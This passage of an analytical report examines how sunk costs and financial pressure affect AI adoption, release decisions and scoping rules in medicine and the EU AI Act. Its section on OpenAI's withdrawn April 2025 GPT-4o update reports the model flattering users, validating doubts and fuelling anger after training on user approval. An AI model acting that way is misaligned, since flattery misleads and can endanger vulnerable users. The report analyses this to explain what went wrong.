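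Emergn's results are some of the most direct survey evidence that sunk costs affect decisions about AI, but the evidence isn't strong. Emergn advises companies on managing technology projects, so it benefits if executives think they are bad at stopping projects. The question also covered projects other than AI. Leaders who said that sunk costs kept a project going were giving their own explanation, which nobody checked against what the company had spent.

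A 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, which sells market research, found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The two surveys are compatible, because a company can abandon many projects and still abandon each one too late. To find out whether sunk costs cause the delay, researchers would need to compare projects with equally poor prospects but different amounts already spent.

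Returns on AI use are also uneven. Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on AI, surveyed nearly 12,000 frontline employees for a 2026 report. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that 42% said regular AI use saved them about a working day a week, but 66% had received little or no guidance on how to use the time they saved. At JPMorgan, only 5% of about 1,000 uses of AI have a "significant" impact, according to LeMagIT (2026). That could still be a good result, since 50 valuable uses may easily pay for 950 minor ones, but it means the number of uses is a poor measure of their value.

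The best data on returns come from an academic study of software development, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). It analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms, using a difference-in-differences design based on the firms' different AI adoption dates. Both coding assistants and agents made developers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, the stage at which colleagues check a change before it goes live. Token counts would not have revealed this problem, because they rise with the amount of code developers produce, whether or not it passes review.

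### Whether targets have caused serious errors

There is very little evidence that usage targets have led to errors in consequential work. The closest comes from a Meta developer, who told Orosz that careless use of AI-generated code seemed to have caused some serious outages. The developer thought a colleague behind one of the outages had cared more about producing a lot of code than about its quality. This is one person's impression, and software companies also had outages before token leaderboards existed.

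Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision. This suggests that agents produce more faulty code, or at least code that reviewers like less. But the study measured the effect of adopting agents, not of setting targets for their use, and faults that reviewers catch don't harm customers. The risk to customers would be greater if a target also pushed reviewers to hand their checking to AI.

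There is even less evidence from outside software. Reporting on the targets has focused on developers, whose work is usually checked by colleagues and automated tests. A target for loan officers or claims handlers would be more worrying, because they could meet it by using a language model for decisions that nobody had tested it on.

Amazon and Meta probably already have the records to investigate whether their leaderboards made people careless when writing software. They know how many tokens each employee used and which code changes caused outages. If the leaderboards did make people careless, outages per thousand code changes should have fallen after the companies withdrew the leaderboards, most of all in the teams that had competed hardest.

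## AI developers under pressure to earn back their spending

The companies that build AI models and data centres have spent far more on AI than any hospital or bank, and they decide when a model is ready for others to use. By October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, leases, equipment and energy, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. Some of the leases run for 30 years, and some of the money is for other things, such as Meta's consumer hardware.

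Investors expect a return on this spending. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in history, now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. The technology analyst Gil Luria said in Fortune (2026) that shareholders want returns, not added investment. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England says it is uncertain how much AI investment will turn into earnings. According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, the Bank also warned that share prices still look high on some measures and depend heavily on technology companies delivering the AI profits that investors expect (*英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*).

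All of this pressures AI companies to sell. Whether it is sunk-cost pressure depends on how much of the money they have already spent.

### Which of the money is sunk

Most of the $3 trillion is not a sunk cost, because the companies haven't spent it yet. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have already spent a separate $1.1 trillion on AI infrastructure since 2023, according to a Financial Times count reported in Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). Some of that isn't sunk either, because a company with more chips than it needs can sell or rent out the extra ones.

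| Money | Can the company still avoid or recover it? | When it can rationally affect a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Past training runs | No | Never, except as information |
| Chips and buildings already bought | Partly, by selling or renting them out | When the company could earn more from another use |
| Signed leases and orders | Partly, by cancelling, renegotiating or subletting | When it can avoid some of the cost, or is short of cash |
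| Debt | Not without defaulting | When it might be unable to pay |
| Future training runs | Yes | Whenever the company decides whether to train |

A lease that a company can neither cancel nor sublet is almost a sunk cost. The payments lie in the future, but no decision about a model will change them. The lease can still affect a rational company's decisions if the company might run out of money. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in cash and owes $3 billion in data-centre rent at the end of the year. If it releases a model now, without enough testing, it will earn $1.5 billion this year and lose $2 billion later through lawsuits and departing customers. If it tests the model properly first, it will earn $0.8 billion this year and avoid the later losses. If it owed no rent, it should wait. But because it does, waiting leaves it $200 million short, and if it cannot borrow that much, it may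 release early to survive the year. Its users would then get a poorly tested model, but not because of a sunk-cost effect, since the developer is reasoning about a future bill.

The largest sunk costs often fall on companies other than those that release the models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. The two developers account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion that customers have agreed to pay the major cloud providers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, which adds that outside investment in the developers made these deals possible. Some of that investment came from the cloud companies themselves. When a developer spends a cloud company's investment on renting that company's computers, the cloud company records the same dollars first as an investment and then as revenue. The Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex,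 circular and opaque".

A developer like OpenAI mainly faces future rent for computing power, plus the sunk cost of its past research and training. The cloud companies have less reason to push for any particular release while demand for their chips is so strong. The Next Web reports in *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has compared the present spending to the early years of Amazon's cloud business, when the company invested for years before demand caught up. If he is right, the spending is a reason for patience, though he has an obvious interest in reassuring shareholders.

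### GPT-4o's one week of safety tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The complaint is about how little time the testers had. They did finish, and nobody has shown that they missed a catastrophic risk.

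Rivalry explains the hurry to release GPT-4o better than past spending does. OpenAI released the model on a Monday, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The sunk-cost effect might make a company reluctant to abandon a model, but it doesn't explain the release date. OpenAI could not recover what it had spent on training, and it would have had the same model to sell after three more weeks of tests. Waiting also has future costs, such as rent and lost sales.

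In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They did not mention past spending, but this is only weak evidence against sunk-cost pressure, since they were asking the US government to support international coordination and had little reason to discuss their employers' finances.

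### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 is much better documented. It made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gives an unusually frank account of the warnings it overrode.

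OpenAI updates a model by training it further. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

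The company then checked the new version in several ways.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was a particularly bad check for sycophancy, because people tend to like being agreed with and a more sycophantic model would do better. The update had also been trained partly on the same kind of approval, so the two favourable results from users were largely the same evidence.

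The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the new version.

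Investment is an even weaker explanation for this release than for the first one. The update was a modest revision of an existing model, one of a series since May 2024, and OpenAI abandoned it four days after starting the rollout. A company showing escalation of commitment would have defended it for longer. OpenAI also doesn't mention a rival's launch or a fixed deadline, although a company explaining its own mistake might leave that out.

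The most likely cause of the error is that OpenAI used users' approval as a measure of quality. A company that wants more users will track whether people like its product. But a company with no interest in growth could have made the same error if it sincerely believed that people know what is good for them. Managers who set usage targets for employees made a similar mistake.

Neither episode rules out sunk-cost pressure on other releases. Researchers could look for it in records that only the developers have, by comparing models whose training went over budget for unrelated reasons, such as a hardware failure, with similar models that came in on budget. If developers tested the over-budget models less, past spending would be a plausible cause. The researchers would also have to check that the overrun hadn't left the developer behind schedule or short of cash, since either would be a rational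 reason to hurry.

### Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons

Developers also turn down uses that would earn them money. Anthropic, for example, recently refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Anthropic said it restricted weapons use because AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, as Reuters reports in *US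 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It objected to domestic surveillance because it considers such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that better testing would not resolve.

The two sides applied different standards. A contract for any lawful use makes legality the only limit, whereas Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons. A use can be lawful but untested, as with much off-label prescribing.

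In response, Hegseth determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. President Trump also banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Anthropic challenged these measures under two laws, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and blocked the wider bans, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation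 to fail. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The majority's concern is serious, because a commander can't depend on a system that might refuse an order halfway through a mission. That concern is a reason for the military to buy from someone else, but it doesn't show that Claude is reliable enough to control weapons. The court was deciding whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Claude, not how well Claude would perform in combat.

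Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A developer desperate to earn back its spending would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the refusal is good evidence that financial pressure doesn't always determine what a developer does. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic commercially. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice. A company that competes for scarce researchers on that basis might lose some of them by accepting the terms.

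Sunk costs did not stop the Pentagon from ordering the removal of Claude from its information systems, even though this would waste some of what it had spent on integrating the software. The order was part of a political dispute as well as a purchasing decision, so it may be weak evidence of how a company would treat software it had paid for.

### The November 2026 pause

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and could be stolen. He added that no incident had prompted the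 delay and that it could last longer than six weeks.

Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the next one, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company is moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

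Anthropic's pause on releases is better evidence against sunk-cost pressure than its delay of the training run, if it has finished models that it would otherwise have put on general sale. When Anthropic postponed the run, it had not yet spent most of what the run would cost, so sunk costs put little pressure on it to start sooner. It may have been paying for computers reserved for the run, but it could presumably use them for other work in the meantime. Holding back a finished model is harder for a company that feels it must recover its spending, because it has already spent the money and the model earns much less until release. However, a pause in general release may still allow Anthropic to supply selected customers.

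Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can use the six weeks to find better training methods and start in January with a better plan.

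The forecasters expect the 14-day wait to have a larger effect than postponing a single run. They estimate that if Anthropic kept to it for every new model during a period of very rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These estimates come from a model of events that have never happened, so the exact figures deserve little confidence. The comparison between the two measures is more persuasive, because the wait applies to every new model and its delays can add up.

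Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay cost Anthropic. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead an employee to blow the whistle. Reassigning more than 100 technical staff does look expensive, since they would otherwise be improving the company's products.

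*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Shareholders evidently weren't demanding the fastest possible return, or they thought that better security would protect later profits. One morning's trading is weak evidence for either explanation. But if caution raises the share price, a company may be cautious for the same financial reasons that might lead another to rush.

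Critics doubt that a company can be trusted to restrain itself. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, in September, he acknowledged that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him about the incentives but pointed out that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The later pause shows that Anthropic will accept some delay, but the company raised its money first and can end the pause whenever it likes.

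### A model with no single validated use

Anthropic's existing models remain on sale during the pause, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and customers can keep finding new uses for them. This makes the idea of a validated use hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Lunit's X-ray system reports ten findings, so a hospital that wants to use it on children knows what to test. A language model, by contrast, will attempt almost anything a user types. Just 50 tasks, ten groups of people and five settings would produce 2,500 combinations, and a developer that tested 100 of them thoroughly would have covered 4%.

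Developers deal with this by testing general abilities. OpenAI describes its automated tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat as a proxy for how useful a model is to users. The tests that could block a release in early 2025 mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. A model can do well on both kinds of test and still give bad advice to a well-meaning person who is thinking of leaving a job or a marriage.

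That is close to what went wrong with the April update. OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year before and had not made a primary focus. Millions of individuals each chose this use for themselves. No manager decided to extend the product to it, and no customer bought the product for that purpose and then looked for ways to fill spare capacity. Flattery that would only annoy someone who wants help with a spreadsheet can be dangerous to someone in distress.

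A surgical robot or imaging system is usually put to a new use when someone in the organization takes a step such as booking a different operation or adding an examination code. With a general-purpose model, new uses are available from the first day unless the developer forbids or blocks them. Financial pressure would therefore show up mainly in the uses a developer fails to restrict. This is hard to observe because developers don't announce the restrictions they decided not to impose. The Pentagon dispute was unusual because a customer publicly demanded that a developer lift a restriction.

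The customer often has less reason to hesitate than a hospital buying a specialised system. Suppose a bank has a flat licence for a language model that its staff use to summarise reports. Trying the model on loan applications requires no new purchase or technical work, and the answers will probably look sensible. The developer has never tested the model on that bank's applicants and may not know the bank is doing this. The bank may assume that a famous developer's model has passed the necessary tests. Each can reasonably think the other is responsible, and the developer earns more if the bank goes ahead.

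Forbidding every untested use would be a mistake. Much of the value of these models comes from uses that their developers didn't foresee, and most of those are low-risk, such as helping a student with an unusual hobby. Developers can also see patterns in how people use their models, which gives them an advantage over the makers of drugs and surgical robots. OpenAI, for example, learned that personal advice had become a common use and said that it would make this a bigger part of its safety work. But learning afterwards is a poor substitute for testing first when mistakes are serious and hard to notice, as in lending.

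Even if a customer validates a model locally, the developer may later change it. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. It didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about them. A company that tested ChatGPT in March 2025 for answering customer complaints would have been using a noticeably more sycophantic model by 25 April, with no obvious sign that its test results were out of date.

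## Rules that tie a system to a stated purpose

A scoping policy limits a system to named uses. It may come from the law, the supplier's contract or the organization that bought the system. The limit is most likely to hold up under sunk-cost pressure if the organization accepts it before paying. A hospital that agrees in advance to use a system only on adults' chest X-rays has no purchase to justify yet. A year later, if the system sits idle for half the day, the hospital's managers may want to add uses. Whether the limit holds then depends on who can change it and whether that person gains from wider use.

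### Medical devices and planned changes

Medical device law has the most developed rules for tying a system to a stated purpose. The maker declares the use for which it offers the product, called the intended purpose, and this determines what evidence it needs. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker compares the two devices' intended use, technology and test performance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, though apparently none that uses generative AI.

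A maker that declares its system is for reading adults' chest X-rays has to show how well it works on them. If the maker adds children to the declared purpose, it should also add evidence about children, but makers of some AI devices labelled for children had tested them only on adults. Makers have a reason to declare a narrow purpose, because testing then costs less. Doctors are free to use the system off-label, so the maker may still earn money from the uses it left out.

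The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. This approach suits software less well than simple instruments such as scalpels, so in 2022 Congress authorised the predetermined change control plan. As part of its application, the maker describes the changes it intends to make later and how it will assess each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

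For example, a maker might plan to retrain its X-ray system every year on images from new scanners. Its plan could require each new version to find at least 92% of abnormalities in 2,000 X-rays that it has not trained on, with no more false alarms than before. The maker could then sell a version that finds 94%, but would have to go back to the FDA before selling one that finds 90%. The maker commits to the pass mark before paying for the retraining. If it could choose the mark after spending $3 million on a version that finds 90%, it might persuade itself that 90% was enough.

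A change control plan covers the maker's changes to a device, but not a hospital's decision to start using the unchanged device on children's X-rays. It also covers only one device at a time. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another, on the ward, uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it under an agreed plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But if some patients move from high risk to low risk, the ward system will now raise alarms for them less readily, and nobody has tested it with the new scores.

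### Decision-support software outside FDA review

A declared purpose has little force if the law doesn't treat the software as a medical device. American law excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions from its definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To be excluded, the software must work from medical information such as records and guidelines, and must not analyse images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must support a health professional's judgement, not advise patients directly. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

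Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options would normally fail these tests. Since January 2026, the FDA has said that it will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA gives pairs of examples to show the limits of this policy.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
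|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart and circulatory problems | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a treatment path for chronic back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements |

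Most of these distinctions are sensible. A doctor with an hour to spare can check a recommendation against the guidelines, but in an emergency she is more likely to accept the software's suggestion. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the agency deleted an explicit condition about time-critical decisions. Many readers therefore thought it had relaxed this rule, but its examples still treat software for such decisions as a device.

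The weakness is that nobody outside the company has to check the evidence for software the FDA doesn't regulate. The FDA recommends that the maker describe, in plain language, the intended patients, the data behind the software and the results of validation studies. A product like Watson for Oncology might well be unregulated, since one of the FDA's examples of such software searches clinical studies to rank approved chemotherapy drugs for a clinician. Hospitals would have learned from an honest description that Watson's training relied on hypothetical patients, but no FDA reviewer would have checked whether the description was honest.

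The FDA was responding to critics who thought its 2022 guidance was too strict. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee and accused the agency of inhibiting innovation with conditions the statute didn't require. In January 2025, the FDA was still defending some of the positions it has since loosened, according to the National Law Review. The change probably makes useful tools available sooner, but it also lets a hospital extend a language model from writing summaries to recommending treatment without any regulator examining the new use.

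### TORTUS and Numan

On 5 February 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on how to keep medical products built on language models within their purpose. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the views of delegates from companies, the health service, universities and patient groups. These views are not agency policy. Much of the discussion was about two real products, TORTUS and Numan's health coach.

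TORTUS transcribes medical consultations, picks out the clinically relevant parts and drafts notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest of four risk classes in UK law. If it began to support diagnosis or treatment decisions, it would probably move to a higher class and need more evidence.

It's hard to say exactly when a note-taking system moves from documentation to clinical advice. Suppose a patient mentions that she is tired and breathless. Recording both symptoms is documentation, while telling the doctor to consider anaemia is clinical advice. But a summary can also influence the diagnosis through what it omits. If it leaves out the patient's recent heavy bleeding, the doctor may not think of anaemia.

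The delegates also saw that TORTUS could become riskier while its declared purpose stayed the same. Connecting it more deeply to patients' records would make its errors more serious. And as its notes become more accurate, clinicians may stop checking them, which would weaken that safeguard.

Numan, a digital healthcare provider, offers an AI health coach called Nu. It presents Nu as a wellness tool, which puts Nu outside medical device law, but it wants Nu to explain customers' blood test results. The delegates thought Nu would approach the legal boundary when it began to interpret a person's medical data to diagnose, manage or treat a condition. The current rules don't make clear whether telling a customer that she has low iron counts as a diagnosis, or whether only telling her that she is anaemic does.

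The delegates gave a lot of weight to wording. They regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice but not "You may have this disease", because the second leaves the decision to the user. This seems a poor test. A company could pass it by adding "may" to every sentence, and a worried customer would probably react much the same way to either wording. It also fits badly with the existing rules, under which even an indicative diagnosis may count as a direct one when the user is a member of the public.

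A disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" leaves every function of the product available, and the delegates thought it was not enough to keep a product outside medical device law or to protect patients. They wanted makers to build in technical limits, such as restricting answers to predefined uses, switching off diagnostic output in tools that aren't meant for clinical use, or prompting users to see a professional when they enter something worrying.

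The workshop also discussed how to notice that a product is outgrowing its purpose.

| Where to look | Possible sign of a wider purpose |
|---|---|
| Product description | Verbs such as "diagnose", "screen" or "prescribe" |
| Name | "Clinical Companion" for a tool that isn't clinical |
| Output | Changes to a dose or treatment, or a prediction of disease |
| Customer reviews | Users describing uses that the maker didn't intend |
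| Clinicians | Reports of patients acting on the product's advice |

An outsider can check the description and the name before anyone uses the product. Customer reviews are a weaker safeguard if only the maker reads them. When a customer praises Nu for spotting her thyroid problem, Numan could treat the review as a warning or as an idea for a new feature. Clinicians, whom the delegates called "smoke detectors", usually don't share the maker's interest in the product's growth. The delegates also suggested a system for reporting products used outside their purpose, similar to how researchers report security flaws. For now, if a product isn't legally a device, its maker has no duty under device law to monitor it after release.

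Some delegates feared that strict limits would make users lose interest in a product and turn to general-purpose models, which may answer the same question without any of the safeguards. In response, the workshop recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would be hard to enforce, and it would take useful information away from people who can't easily see a doctor.

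The workshop had no figures on how many users switch, but the concern is plausible. It is a stronger argument against refusing to answer than against limits in general. If Nu told a customer which results were outside the normal range, explained what each test measures and offered her an appointment, she would have less reason to paste her results into a chatbot.

### The EU's rule on changing a purpose

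The EU's AI Act applies the idea of intended purpose well beyond medicine. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to choose staff and those that banks use to assess borrowers. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, sets the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales statements.

Counting advertising when determining a system's purpose makes it harder for a provider to forbid a use on paper while promoting it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system would count as high-risk if its provider presented it as broadly applicable and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples promoted them. DLA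 Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that many providers openly advertise their models for recruitment, legal research and decisions by public bodies. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*.

Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers, the organizations that use high-risk systems, to take measures to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions. This duty falls on the organization that paid for the system and may feel pressure to use it more widely, whereas American device law mainly restrains the maker.

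A deployer that changes a system's purpose can also take on the provider's duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the law treats a company as the provider of a high-risk system if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, or substantially modifies one that already was. A bank that licensed a language model to summarise reports and then used it to build a tool for assessing loan applicants would have to document and test that tool as its provider.

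Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Nobody has validated the system on that kind of data. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably count as a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The outcome is less clear if the retailer makes only one change, such as extending the system to applicants for all its jobs or lowering the shortlisting score.

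This rule could weaken the pressure to find new uses. If a new task turns the buyer into a provider, the buyer has to pay for tests, documents and a formal assessment, and a manager who wants to spread the purchase price over more uses has to count those costs. But the expense also gives the company a reason to overlook a change of purpose.

General-purpose assistants make that easy. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff an AI assistant, and people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, though they still do the ranking themselves. It is unclear whether this use makes the company a provider. An AI agent that acts across a company's systems is a harder problem because it might start doing high-risk work that no one assigned to it.

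The original provider must help the new one by handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly prohibited customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a provider that really wants to prevent such uses, but a customer who ignores the prohibition then has to validate the new use without the information that would help most.

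### Which of these duties apply now

The duties on deployers and the rule on changing a purpose do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definition of intended purpose, and most banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
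| Duty to follow instructions, and rule on changing a purpose, for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The definition is therefore in force, but the main duties that depend on it are not. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that duties on the makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These duties mostly concern the model, not what each customer does with it. Separate European rules on medical devices already apply, which is why Lunit's X-ray system has a European certificate with a minimum age.

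High-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A system intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if its design does not change. A private company might therefore keep an old system longer to avoid the cost of making a new one comply.

Unlike the rest of the Act, the new ban on sexual images can apply even if a provider never intended its system to make them. A provider breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban therefore covers what a system can do as well as what its provider declares it is for. This works because the forbidden output is fairly easy to define. A similar rule for untested uses would be much harder to write, since a good summary of a CV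 looks the same whatever the employer does with it.

### Who can lift the limit

An organization can limit a system's use through written terms, technical restrictions, or monitoring. All three can fail if the person who controls the limit benefits from lifting it.

| Limit | Who can lift it | Whether that person gains from wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose of a medical device | The maker, usually after a new review | The maker gains, but the reviewer doesn't |
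| Supplier's terms of use | The supplier | Yes, through more sales |
| Buyer's own policy | The buyer's managers | Often, if they have to justify the purchase |
| Technical block that the supplier controls | The supplier | Yes |
| Setting that the buyer controls | The buyer's administrator | Not directly, but the administrator's managers may |
| Monitoring of actual use | Whoever receives the warnings, by ignoring them | Depends on whom the organization chooses |

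Written terms are easy to write and can describe any purpose, including one that software can't detect, but they work only if people read and obey them. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, the surgeon used the robot on an obese patient although its manual warned against it. Contract terms are also weak when both parties want to relax them. Relaxing them lets the supplier sell more and the buyer get more from its purchase, while the patient or loan applicant who bears the risk has no say. Suppliers sometimes hold to their terms even when it hurts them, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use, but nothing required it to refuse.

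Technical restrictions work even if nobody has read the manual. An imaging system could reject any X-ray whose file gives the patient's age as under 14. An administrator who wanted to include younger children would then have to ask the supplier to remove the block, which would at least make the extension a deliberate decision. If the age limit were an ordinary setting, the administrator could quickly change it without asking the supplier.

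Software can detect a new group of patients much more easily than a new purpose. A language model can receive the same request to summarise a CV whether the reader wants to prepare for an interview or decide whom to reject. A supplier could block all CVs, but that would also stop people from using the model to improve their own. Technical limits on general-purpose systems therefore work best for uses that are clear from the request itself, such as ranking job applicants.

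Monitoring can catch uses that nobody thought to forbid. If a hospital's records show that 300 of the 10,000 scans its system read last month were of children under 14, the hospital knows it has used the system beyond its label. Monitoring can also reveal changes that no one at the hospital made. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), lists the risk that a device will get worse because another company has changed the general-purpose model inside it. It also warns that a device may perform worse in a context different from the one in which it was validated.

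Monitoring finds the problem only after people have been exposed to it. For language models, it may also involve reading employees' or patients' conversations, which many people would reasonably object to. A warning also achieves little if it goes to the executive who bought the system and hopes usage will rise, because that executive could see the 300 children's scans as growth.

A hospital with an imaging system would probably do best with a technical block on untested age groups and a monthly count sent to someone outside the department that paid for the system. A company with a general-purpose assistant has to rely more on written rules and checks of how staff use the answers. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these limits reduces untested use. Researchers could do so by recording how a group of companies use their AI systems before the postponed EU rules take effect in December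 2027, then checking whether untested high-risk uses fall more than at similar companies outside the EU.

### Whether narrow scopes block useful work

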